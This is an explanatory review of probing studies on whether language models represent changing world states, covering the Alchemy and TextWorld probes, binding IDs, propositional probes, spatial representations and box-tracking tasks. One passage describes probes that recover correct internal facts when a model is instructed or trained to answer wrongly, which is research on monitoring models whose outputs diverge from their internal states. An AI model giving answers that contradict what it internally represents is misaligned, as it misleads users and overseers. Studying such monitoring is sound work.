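A year before the Othello-GPT study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested whether models pretrained on ordinary text represent a scene that changes as the text goes on. (Belinda Li, the first author, is not the Li of the Othello-GPT study.) Li, Nye and Andreas applied linear probes and interventions to BART-base (139 million parameters) and T5-base (220 million), using texts describing scenes whose true state a program can compute. Both models are now mainly of historical interest, but the method became the starting point for later work.

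Li and colleagues probed the encoder, the part of each model that reads the input and produces a vector for every token. The decoder uses those vectors to write the output.

### Seven beakers and a locked door

The Alchemy dataset describes seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) gives an example with three beakers, which hold 1 unit of green, 2 of red and 3 of red. The instructions are "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1" and then "Mix". A reader has to work out that the last red beaker is the third one, that beaker 1 now holds 4 units, and that green and red make brown, a colour the text never mentions. At the end, beaker 1 has 4 units of brown, beaker 2 still has 2 of red, and beaker 3 is empty.

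The original dataset didn't describe the beakers' initial contents in words, so Li and colleagues added a description in a fixed form at the start of each text. They used 3,657 instruction sequences for training and 245 for testing.

The program TextWorld generates text adventures, games in which a player types commands and reads what happens. In slides on the work, Andreas (2021) shows a game that begins in a study with an empty mantle, a closed toolbox and a locked door. Li and colleagues recorded 4,000 playthroughs in 79 such worlds for training and 500 in nine other worlds for testing. The room layout was always the same, but the objects and their locations varied. Three automated players played the games, one perfectly and two with random actions mixed in. Researchers later used TextWorld to build a planning task called COOK.

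Before probing BART and T5, Li and colleagues trained them further on the text of each dataset. The models learned to predict the next instruction in Alchemy, and the next command and the game's response in TextWorld. This training never gave them the state itself, but the main results still come from models adapted to these texts. The scores without this extra training are therefore more relevant to general pretrained models.

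### True, false and unknown facts

The moves of a chess game fully determine the position, but a player in a text adventure may not know what is behind a door. Li and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of an information state from linguistics. A situation is a complete description of which facts hold, and an information state is the set of all situations that fit the text so far. A fact is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise.

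Suppose the possible objects are a chest, a key and an apple. If the text reads "The only thing in the chest is an old key", it is true that the chest contains the key and false that it contains the apple, although the text doesn't mention an apple. Whether somebody has eaten the apple remains unknown. If the player then picks up the key, the chest becomes empty, even if the text doesn't mention the chest again.

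Alchemy has no unknown facts, because each text starts with a full description. For TextWorld, the game program records everything that is true, but not what a reader could have inferred. To estimate this, Li and colleagues trained another copy of BART to list the true and false facts from a transcript, and labelled a fact unknown when this copy's output was uncertain. This makes the labels less independent of the models than chessboard labels are. A fact that is hard for BART to infer is more likely to be labelled unknown, and the probe then doesn't have to recover it.

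### A probe for any fact

The chess probes had separate weights for each square and each type of piece. That doesn't work when every world has different objects. Li and colleagues built a probe that takes a fact as part of its input, in three steps:

1. The proposition embedder turns the fact into a vector. It writes the fact as a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 red", runs the sentence through the encoder under test, and averages the vectors of its tokens.
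2. The localizer chooses where in the text to look. For Alchemy, it averages the encoder's vectors over the eight tokens that give the beaker's initial contents. For TextWorld, it averages over every mention of the object, or of both objects if the fact is a relation between them.
3. The classifier compares the two vectors. For Alchemy, it multiplies the text vector h by a learned matrix W, adds a learned vector b, and scores each possible content by the dot product e · (Wh + b), where e is the vector for the fact. The content with the highest score is the answer. For TextWorld, the classifier has one matrix each for true, false and unknown, and the label with the highest score wins.

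All facts share the same learned weights, so the researchers could use the probe on worlds that were not in its training data.

The results depend heavily on how the first step represents a fact. When Li and colleagues instead described each beaker's contents with a hand-designed list of numbers, which a small trained network turned into a vector, BART's score on Alchemy fell from 75.0% of beakers to 45.7%. They conclude that the state is linear in the model's own sentence vectors but not in these hand-designed features. The probes on Othello-GPT similarly depended on the choice of labels.

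But using the same encoder for both vectors gives the Alchemy probe an easy way to guess. If the third beaker starts with 2 units of red, the text describes it in nearly the same words as the sentence "the third beaker has 2 red". The two vectors should be similar before the probe has learned anything about draining or pouring, so a matrix that barely changes them would tend to pick the initial contents.

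### Scores for objects and whole states

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for T5 and the baselines. In the entity-level scores, a beaker, an object or a pair of objects counts as correct only if the probe predicts every fact about it correctly.

| Model or baseline | Alchemy: entities | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and trained on the dataset | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
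| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network trained on the dataset only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Always the initial state | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues report the best result from designs like BART's and T5's for the two networks without pretraining. BART itself did slightly worse than T5 in the main test, getting 7.6% of whole states correct on Alchemy and 48.7% on TextWorld.

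The baselines for single entities are high. On TextWorld, always giving the most frequent answer is right 81.8% of the time, slightly more often than the probe on a network trained only on the dataset. The probe on T5 is right 96.9% of the time, which closes about 83% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. On Alchemy, it closes only about a third of the gap between the no-change baseline and a perfect score.

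Whole-state accuracy separates the models more clearly, but the no-change baseline in Alchemy could hardly score above zero on it, because nearly every instruction changes at least one beaker. T5's 14.3% is also about what its 75.5% accuracy on single beakers would predict if errors on the seven beakers were independent (0.755^7 = 14.0%).

The TextWorld results are stronger evidence that pretraining on language helps. T5 without any training on the games reached 38.9%, while a network trained only on the games reached 14.4%. The chess experiments with ChessGPT had no comparison of this kind. Li and colleagues attribute the representations mainly to pretraining, which is reasonable for TextWorld. But the network without pretraining had only 4,000 playthroughs from which to learn English, so it may have had trouble understanding the sentences rather than tracking the state.

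BART's errors on TextWorld were mostly about relations. The probe got every property (such as whether a door is locked) right in 94.5% of states, but got every relation right in only 49.6%. It was wrong on 11.8% of facts about which room lies north, south, east or west of another. The error rate was 1.2% for facts about what is inside what, and less than 0.5% for facts about what is locked, closed or open.

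Li and colleagues suggest that some facts appear more directly in the text than others. A reader can locate the key from the command "put key in drawer" alone. To work out that the kitchen is east of the bedroom, the reader has to combine "go east" and "You enter the kitchen" with the name of the previous room. The errors are still surprising, because the map was the same in every world and the probe could have learned it from its training examples.

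### Which words carry the state

To find out where Alchemy's state is stored, Li and colleagues trained separate probes on each token of the initial description. Probes worked best on the description of the beaker in question, especially on its colour word. According to Andreas's slides, probes on the colour word scored 74.3% for BART and 67.9% for T5, while probes on the word that numbers the beaker, such as "third", scored 41.4% and 58.1%. Probes on the description of a different beaker did little better than always guessing the most frequent final state.

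The colour word also states part of the initial contents, so these scores don't all reflect tracking. Always reporting the initial contents would be right for 62.7% of beakers, only about five points below T5's score at that word.

For TextWorld, the researchers paired objects at random and tried to read the facts about one object from mentions of the other. For example, they might use only the vectors for "old key" to test whether the chest is open. They restricted this test to texts that mention both objects. T5's whole-state accuracy was 53.8% using the right object and 50.4% using the other. BART's was 50.2% either way. The scores for single entities fell by one to three points.

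Li and colleagues find that information about an entity's state is roughly localized to mentions of that entity, though this depends on the dataset and model. The description fits Alchemy much better than TextWorld. In TextWorld, every vector in a transcript may contain information about the whole scene. The probe may also rely partly on what is usually true of chests at that stage of a game, since the proposition embedder always specifies which object the question concerns. The low scores of the untrained network and the most-frequent baseline suggest that such guesses can't fully explain the results.

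The researchers compare this test to the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, in which a good probe should do much worse on the control labels. By that standard, a gap of 3.4 points is poor. But the vector for the key might contain information about the chest, so a high score from the wrong object's vector doesn't necessarily mean the probe is flawed.

### Making two beakers read as empty

The Alchemy intervention tests whether the decoder uses the state represented in the encoder's vectors. Suppose beaker 1 has 2 units of green, beaker 2 has 2 of red, and beaker 3 has 1 of green.

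1. The researchers write two texts with this same beginning. One continues with an instruction to drain 2 from beaker 1, and the other with an instruction to drain 2 from beaker 2.
2. They run both texts through the encoder. The words that describe beaker 2's initial contents are identical in the two texts, but their vectors differ, because the encoder has also read the instruction.
3. In the encoding of the first text, they replace the vectors for beaker 2's description with those from the second text.
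4. The decoder writes the next instruction from this spliced encoding.

If the vectors carry the current state, the decoder should now treat beakers 1 and 2 as empty, so "Mix the third beaker" would make sense but mixing either of the others would not. No text produced this combination of vectors, and the spliced encoding contains no instruction to drain beaker 2. The decoder can therefore learn that beaker 2 is empty only from the vectors for its initial description, even though that text describes it as full.

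The table shows how often T5's next instruction was possible in each situation.

| Encoding given to the decoder | Possible if beaker 1 is empty | Possible if beaker 2 is empty | Possible if both are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that drains beaker 1 | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| Text that drains beaker 2 | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Spliced | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

T5 made mistakes even without a splice. If its errors for the two beakers were independent, about 81% of its instructions should fit both (0.930 × 0.872), so 75.4% is close to the best result the test could give. The splice affected BART less, with 57.7% after it compared with 20.4% and 16.1% before.

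This is good evidence that the decoder uses these vectors. A useful additional control would be to splice in beaker 2's description from a text that drains beaker 3. If the decoder still avoided beaker 2, the cause would be the disruption from splicing rather than the information that the beaker is empty. The researchers also ran the intervention on computer-generated instructions with fixed wording, which are easier than the ones people wrote. On texts of this kind, BART's probe got 88.2% of beakers and 35.9% of whole states right.

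### Emptied beakers and mixed ones

Li and colleagues considered whether the probes might just match words in the text with words in the facts. In Alchemy, the words of the initial description match the correct answer only when the beaker hasn't changed, so the no-change baseline accounts for such matching. In TextWorld, "You close the chest" shares a word with the fact that the chest is closed, but not with the fact that it is no longer open. Only about half the actions share any words with the facts. The researchers conclude that word overlap can't fully explain the results.

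But a single word can reveal the answer without matching it. In "Drain the fourth beaker", the word "drain" implies that the beaker is now empty, whatever was in it before. Kim and Schuster therefore divided Alchemy's beaker states by how hard they are to infer. In 62.7% of cases, the beaker still had its initial contents, and in another 24.9% it had started with liquid and was now empty. The remaining 12.4% were the hard cases, which required combining the initial contents with later instructions. The probe was right in 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the hard ones.

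The error analysis by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When BART's probe was wrong about a beaker, it always predicted either the initial contents (36.8% of errors) or empty (63.2%). Together with Kim and Schuster's figures, this suggests that the linear probe did little more than detect whether each beaker was now empty. A rule that correctly identified which beakers were empty and repeated the initial contents for the rest would score 87.6%, well above T5's 75.5%.

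The splice has the same limitation because it only tests beakers that an instruction has drained completely. Together, the probe and the splice support a narrower claim than the paper's, namely that the encoders mark which beakers are empty and the decoders use that mark. They provide almost no evidence that a linear probe can find the new contents of a beaker after pouring or mixing.

That information might still be present in a non-linear form. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the encoder's vectors, it got the whole state right 53.5% of the time, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe and never when the encoder was untrained. But the encoder's vectors contain the initial description and the instructions, so the decoder may have learned to work out the results of the pouring and mixing itself.

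Kim and Schuster concluded that the Alchemy results don't settle whether language models track entities, and designed a task with objects in boxes to avoid these shortcuts. Their objection applies less directly to TextWorld, where T5 scores far above the baselines for whole states, which are low but above zero.

### Choosing a possible next instruction

A model that knows which beakers are empty should avoid instructions that need liquid from them. In *Baked-in State Probing* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022), the group that had tested chess models with unfinished moves adapted that test to Alchemy. For each of 100 test texts, they listed every instruction that could be carried out next. They then checked whether the list included the instruction that BART rated most probable out of 100 candidates.

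After the same training on Alchemy that Li and colleagues had used, BART chose a possible instruction 48% of the time. Random choice would succeed about 46% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that the model either doesn't capture the state or doesn't use it when predicting the next sentence.

They also trained versions of BART to write out the current state when given a special marker. The table compares these with the original version, whose state scores come from the linear probe.

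| Version of BART | Beakers correct | Whole states correct | Possible next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructions only | 75.0% | 7.6% | 48% |
| Also trained to write the state, as a separate task | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| Also trained to write the state before the next instruction | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

The higher scores show that a model of BART's size can learn to track much of Alchemy's state if its training includes the answers, but not what BART learns without those answers. The state scores also come from two different methods, because the improved versions produce the state as text and need no probe.

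The test of next instructions seems to contradict the intervention. After a text that drained one beaker, 96.2% of the instructions that BART wrote were possible with that beaker empty. But Li and colleagues had trained that copy of BART on instructions in a fixed wording, and it only had to avoid a beaker that the latest sentence had drained. It also wrote its own instructions, while the copy that Toshniwal and colleagues tested had to rank a list in which more than half the instructions were impossible. A model could do well on recently emptied beakers and still fail to keep track of a longer sequence, where some beakers hold mixtures.

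The linear probe also did worse on longer sequences, getting 11.3% of beakers wrong after one instruction and 33.4% after four. With only 100 test texts, BART's 48% has a margin of error of about ten points, which rules out reliable use of the state but not a modest effect.

### Reading in both directions

The encoders of BART and T5 are bidirectional, so each token's vector can include information from later tokens as well as earlier ones. If a text contains "the third beaker has 4 blue" and later "Drain 2 from beaker 3", the vectors for the opening words can reflect the draining. This is why the Alchemy probe could test for the final state in the vectors of the initial description, and why the splice worked.

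A left-to-right model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, can't do this. It computes the vectors for the opening words before it reaches the instruction, and nothing that comes later can change them. The same probe on those vectors could at best recover the initial contents or predict what usually happens. Any information about later events would have to be in the vectors of later tokens.

In TextWorld, T5 got 51.5% of whole states right when the probe used only an object's first mention, and 58.6% when it used only the last. In a left-to-right model, the first mention of a chest couldn't show whether the player opened it afterwards. Even the last mention wouldn't reflect a later change that the text implies without naming the chest again, such as the chest becoming empty when the player takes the key.

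Reading in both directions also makes it harder to describe BART and T5 as tracking state incrementally. To probe the state after each instruction, the researchers gave the encoder the whole text up to that point, and it recomputed every vector from the beginning. It therefore didn't have to keep a state from the previous step and update it. But it did produce a final state before anyone asked a question, so this wasn't query-time retrieval either.

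Most general language models now read from left to right, and they may solve the problem differently from BART and T5. In a study of objects in boxes, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B gathered a box's contents only after the box was mentioned in the question.

### Reading TextWorld states in words

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also used TextWorld, but with a left-to-right model, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, and a method for reading its activations without training a probe. In one example, the player is in a bedroom with an antique trunk and a closed wooden door, and tries to open the trunk. The question is whether the door is open or closed.

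The researchers give the model the transcript, followed by the name of the object, and save the activation at that name. They then run the same model on a short prompt containing placeholder tokens, and at the third layer they replace the placeholders' activations with the saved one. The prompt asks the model to answer "open" or "closed". This prompt doesn't include the transcript, so any information about the bedroom has to come from the saved activation.

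With this method, Chen and colleagues recovered the right state 60% to 80% of the time, doing better with activations from later layers. Guessing would be right half the time. A linear probe trained on 100 examples was about as accurate. They had 9,500 examples for training probes, so the method's advantage is that it needs no labelled data, not that it is more accurate. The scores can't be compared directly with T5's 53.8%, which counted a state as correct only if every fact about it was right.

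They also adjusted the data so that a linear probe given only the object's name, or only the transcript, could do no better than chance. This is a useful control, because doors may be closed more often than trunks, but it doesn't separate objects that changed from those that didn't. In the bedroom example, the transcript describes the door as closed and no command affects it, so the model could have simply stored the adjective. Separate scores for objects that the player had opened, closed or unlocked would be more informative.

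The readout depends on the model's ability to follow the prompt as well as on the saved activation. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat gave an answer other than the two options in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the researchers excluded these failures, the smaller models did about as well as the largest. A low score can therefore mean that the model failed to output a state that its activations contained.

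The experiment is limited as evidence of tracking because the object's name comes after the whole transcript. When a left-to-right model reaches the name, it can look back and collect what the text said about that object, so the activation may contain the right state only because the name prompted the model to retrieve it. To test for incremental tracking, researchers would have to read the state from a token between the last event and the name.

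## People, facts and spatial scenes described in a prompt

If nothing changes in a description, a model has nothing to update, but it still has to track which fact belongs to whom. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of a text that says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Thailand with Bob and not with Alice.

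If Alice and Bob swapped countries, the text would contain the same words, so a probe that only detects which names and countries a text mentions would give the same result for both versions.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to its activations at each name and each country. Alice and France get one ID, and Bob and Thailand get another. The activation at the k-th name e is f_E(e) + b_E(k), and the activation at the k-th country a is f_A(a) + b_A(k), where the f terms represent the words and the b terms are the IDs. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose ID matches his.

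The experiments mainly used LLaMA-30B. When the activation at the first country was replaced with one for the first country in a different text, the model gave the new country's capital for Alice and still answered correctly for Bob. Altering the position information so that the two names appeared to have traded places hardly changed the answers, so the tag is not just a word's location.

The most direct test swaps the tags without changing the words. The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging across 500 texts, then added it to one activation and subtracted it from the other. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

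| Edit | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The scores were near zero because the model answered as if Alice and Bob had exchanged countries. Guessing between the two countries would have given 50%. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers.

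The tags also carry over between tasks. In texts about three people, the model was right 88% of the time with tags estimated from the same task and 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 31% for random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, but they also found one question-answering task that models solve differently.

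The first pair gets the same tag whoever is in it, so the tags work much like order numbers, and some later researchers call them ordering IDs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as a common finding that models record the order of entities independently of their content and use that order to find the matching attribute. This falls between incremental tracking and query-time retrieval, because the model attaches the tags while it reads but matches them only when it gets the question.

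### From two people to twenty

An order number is easy to use with two people and harder with twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models supplement it with two other ways of retrieving the answer. Their method relies on a pair of texts:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." The question is what Tim loves.
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea." The question is what Ann loves.

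The researchers run the model on both texts. They then replace the last token's activation in the first run with the one from the second, at a middle layer where the model has not yet retrieved the answer. The new answer depends on what that activation contains.

| Mechanism | What the activation contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The number of the pair (second) | jam |
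| Lexical | The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |

With 20 groups of words in the text, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model located the position only roughly.

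The other two mechanisms fill this gap, and how much each one helps depends on word order. A model that reads left to right can store information about "Tim" at the word "tea" only because "tea" comes later. The lexical mechanism therefore mainly helps when the answer comes last in its group, and the reflexive one when it comes first.

To check whether the reflexive mechanism is simply the finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the first text never mentions. Copying the activation at the same layer as before didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier activation therefore holds a pointer that works only if the word is in the text.

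They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the model's preference for group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, and each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that varies with position and is largest for middle groups. The weights w are learned from the model's answers, with separate lexical and reflexive weights for each position.

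The formula scored 0.95 for Gemma-2-2B on a similarity scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A purely positional account that puts all the probability on one group scored 0.44, less than the 0.5 for treating all groups as equally likely. That comparison makes the older account look worse than it is, because the measure heavily penalises such concentrated predictions. A positional bell curve without the other two mechanisms averages about 0.76.

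The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, especially for groups early in the text. A model that perfectly separates the facts about two people may therefore still confuse people described next to each other when the text includes more of them.

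### Turning activations into a list of facts

If bound words have matching tags, a researcher could read the tags to find out who goes with what. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a decoder that does this. They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on instructions, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation vector. (Jiahai Feng, the first author of both binding studies, is not the Feng of the ChessGPT study.)

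Each text gives the name, country, favourite food and occupation of two people. The words come from fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which allow about 127 billion different pairs of people. That is far too many to train a probe on each complete description, but there are only 131 words to recognise, and the decoder builds the facts from them.

It starts with one linear probe for each list. The country probe, for example, has a direction for each of the 16 countries, calculated as the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe picks the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or none if every product is below a threshold. The researchers read the activations at layer 20, because the activations held the most information about a word in the middle layers, at the word's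 last token.

The next step is to find the part of the activation that holds the tags, which they call the binding subspace. They do this by removing the tags and measuring which changes restore them:

1. Take a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." Move the two names' tags to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. The model can now only guess who lives where.
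2. Add a small vector x to the activation at "John" and another, y, to the one at "Spain". Subtract the same vectors at "Mary" and "Singapore".
3. Ask about both people and call the average probability of the correct country F(x, y). Without x and y, it is 0.5. If x and y act as matching tags, it rises.
4. Compute the matrix H of second derivatives of F, one with respect to x and one with respect to y. Each entry shows how much a change in one dimension at the name and another at the country restores the binding when they occur together.
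5. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find a matrix's strongest directions, and keep the top 50.

The researchers found those 50 dimensions, about 1% of the total, using texts about two people, but the dimensions were enough to swap the bindings of any two people in a text about three. Another method, which learned a subspace by training on two-person texts, couldn't swap the second and third people.

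Last, the decoder compares the activations at two words, Zₛ and Zₜ, within this subspace. Their similarity is d = ZₛᵀUS²UᵀZₜ, where U contains the 50 directions and S their strengths. The decoder assigns each country, food and occupation it has detected to the name with the highest similarity. If "Peru" is more similar to "Greg" than to "Laura", it outputs that Greg lives in Peru.

### Templates, stories and Spanish

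Feng and colleagues trained the decoder on texts that follow one template, with sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy". For harder tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the same facts as short stories and then translated the stories into Spanish. The researchers measured the share of texts for which the decoder got all six facts right and added nothing, which is whole-state accuracy for these small worlds. They also measured overlap, the number of correct facts in the output divided by the number of facts that appear in the output, the truth or both. In addition, they asked the model direct questions, such as what John's occupation is, and limited its answers to the word lists.

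| Text | All six facts: decoder | All six facts: questions | Overlap: decoder | Overlap: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| English story | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translation | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The overlap scores look better partly because a decoder can score above zero without any binding. If it finds the right words but attaches all of them to one person, three of its six facts are correct and the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. The decoder also scored 0.33 on the template texts when the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one. The baseline is therefore about a third, although the paper describes random guessing as close to zero.

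Many of the errors on Spanish texts come from recognising words rather than binding them. The probes found the right pair of foods in only 58% of the translations and the right occupations in 74%. If the four probes' errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 35% of translations, not far above the 26% in which every fact was correct. But probes trained on the English word "apples" often recognised the Spanish one, so they respond to more than spelling. The researchers derived the probes' directions only from template texts, but also used some stories and translations to set the detection thresholds.

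High accuracy on the template proves little, because a rule that attaches each fact to the most recent name would get everything right. The decoder also did well on other sentence orders, such as "Alice lives in France. Germany is where Bob lives", where that rule would place Alice in Germany. It still did well when extra words separated a name from a country.

The decoder was less accurate when the countries came in the opposite order to the names, as in a text that introduces Alice and Bob, then says where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" does. It got both countries right 44% of the time. Random binding would score 25%, and binding only by order would score 0%. In most failures, the decoder gave both countries to the same person. When the researchers required it to assign one country to each person, accuracy rose to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing under that rule.

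The binding subspace therefore contains both the true connections and the order of mention. The model itself seems to mix the two, since it failed badly on direct questions about sentences such as "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France."

The method also becomes less reliable with more people. In a text about three people, the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, although swapping their tags worked. The researchers suspect that the 50 dimensions include some unrelated to binding or leave out some that are relevant to it.

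### Correct facts behind wrong answers

The decoded facts can remain correct when the model's answers are wrong. Feng and colleagues placed the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the texts. The model then rarely answered all six questions correctly, but the decoder did about as well as before. They also trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. The decoder still recovered many of the facts, though fewer than before that training.

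In these cases, the information was present in the activations, and the error arose later, when the model produced its answer. The same could be true of the chess results, where a model that outputs a wrong board could still represent a more accurate one internally. But the first test is an easy case, because the model was following an instruction about how to answer, and that instruction gave it no reason to represent the people differently.

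Gender stereotypes were harder to separate from the representation. When a text gave someone a gender that went against the stereotype for their occupation, both the model's answers and the binding similarities became less accurate. The similarities were affected less than the answers, but bias can evidently enter at the binding stage too.

### Objects above and behind each other

Unlike separate facts about people, the relations in a spatial description should fit together. Going up and then right leads to the same place as going right and then up, and "behind" is the opposite of "in front of". In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic dataset of object positions to test whether a general model's activations have this kind of structure. They call such a structure a linear spatial world model, meaning a linear representation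 of physical space and of how objects are arranged in it.

They trained probes to decode the objects' positions from the activations. Success is weak evidence of a spatial representation if the text states the positions. Given "The cup is behind the lamp", for example, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "behind", just as the country probe detects "Peru", even if the model doesn't represent where things are.

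Tehenan and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether the underlying space is geometrically consistent. If it is, the vector for "above" plus the vector for "to the right of" should match the vector for "above and to the right of", and the vectors for "behind" and "in front of" should point in opposite directions.

A match of this kind within a small subspace is weaker evidence than an equally close match in the full activations, because random vectors tend to be more similar when they have fewer dimensions. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The absolute value of the cosine between two random vectors averages 0.5 in three dimensions and about 0.015 in 3,000 dimensions.

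The researchers also intervened on the model to test whether it uses these representations, and they conclude that language models encode linear spatial world models. But an edit that changes the model's answer from "behind" to "in front of" may only have made a different relation word more likely, without moving an object in an internal scene.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by describing a cup to the left of a lamp and the lamp to the left of a book, then looking for the unstated relation between the cup and the book. They could also change the cup's position in the activations and check whether the model's answers about the other objects are still consistent with each other. The grids inferred from word sequences are similarly ambiguous, because a record of each place's neighbours can look like a map.

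### Facts outside the lists

The decoder for people is more limited than its success on stories suggests. Its word lists are fixed, so it can't report that somebody lives in Portugal, which isn't one of its 16 countries. Researchers could add more words, but a more serious limitation is that the decoder infers the relation from the type of word. It treats every country as a place where somebody lives, so if Greg was born in Peru and lives in Italy, it would report that he lives in both. It also attaches every word it detects to somebody, so a sentence saying that Greg has never been to Peru could lead it to report that he lives there.

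There is some evidence that models represent different relations separately. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) used texts of several sentences in which each entity has several attributes. Linear methods could decode two numbers from a small subspace of the activations, one for the entity and one for the relation, much like the row and column of a table. The results covered several models, including Llama3-8B-Instruct. A decoder that used both numbers might distinguish where Greg was born from where he lives, but these texts were also generated automatically.

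The spatial study also relies on synthetic data. The decoder for people at least works on stories and translations whose wording it wasn't trained on. A comparable test for spatial scenes would use rooms described in ordinary prose, where a reader might have to infer from "she reached over the lamp for the cup" that the cup is behind the lamp.

The tests of the decoder for people use text that states the facts the researchers try to decode. Othello is different because the move list never gives the colour of a flipped disc. Binding shows that a model connects the pieces of a description correctly, which is necessary for tracking a world but easier than working out a state that the text doesn't mention.

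Static descriptions also don't show what happens to an old fact when a new one replaces it. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Peru and later that he has moved to Italy. Both countries are linked to Greg, so matching tags can't show which one is current. The model could remove the old link, mark the new one as more recent, or keep both and choose between them when asked. Feng and colleagues say their method would need to handle state changes, among other things, in larger worlds. For objects that move between boxes, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that Llama-3.1-70B did not consistently encode the whole current state at the final token.

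## Objects moved between boxes: is the state updated step by step?

After reading that Greg has moved to Italy, a model has to stop treating Peru as his home. Stories about objects in boxes test this kind of update with many changes in a row. They can also show whether a model updates the state after each change or retrieves the relevant information only when asked, because the question specifies a box only after all the changes have been described.

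### The box task

Each text in the task by Kim and Schuster describes the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations. An operation puts new objects into a box, removes objects from a box, or moves them from one box to another. Suppose the operations are to put the watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1:

| Box | At the start | At the end |
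|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | nothing |
| 1 | peach | peach, watch, apple |
| 2 | clock, jar | clock |
| 3 | television | television |
| 4 | brain | brain |
| 5 | book | book |
| 6 | pin | pin |

The text then ends with "Box 1 contains", and the model has to complete the sentence. It can list the peach, the watch and the apple in any order, but an answer that leaves one out or adds another object is wrong.

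The researchers chose the objects at random from a list of 100, so knowing where things are usually kept doesn't help a model. They also left out operations like "drain", which allowed a shortcut in the beaker data. For each of 2,200 texts, they asked about all seven boxes before the first operation and after each of the 12 operations, or 91 questions per text.

Each operation changes at most two boxes, so a model that always repeated a box's initial contents would often be right. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box being asked about. In the example, that number is two for Box 1 and zero for Box 3. Their baseline randomly chooses up to three objects from those that appear in the same clause as the box.

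GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated each box's initial contents. A GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, consistently beat the baseline, and it gave a box's complete contents more than 25% of the time even after seven operations on that box. The prompt included two solved examples, so the model might have copied their pattern. To test this, the researchers reworded the task so that the examples and questions had almost no words in common, and accuracy fell only slightly.

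They also trained T5 on the task. It became nearly perfect on new texts with the same wording, while a copy trained from random weights did much worse and almost always answered that the box was empty. Pretraining on ordinary text had evidently helped T5 learn the task, although the related Flan-T5 failed without training on the task.

### Code in the training data

All the GPT-3.5 models that Kim and Schuster tested did better than the GPT-3 models. The researchers suggested that this was because the GPT-3.5 models had been trained on large amounts of computer code. A program often changes the value of a variable, and predicting the next line may depend on the latest value. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained either series, so other differences could explain the gap.

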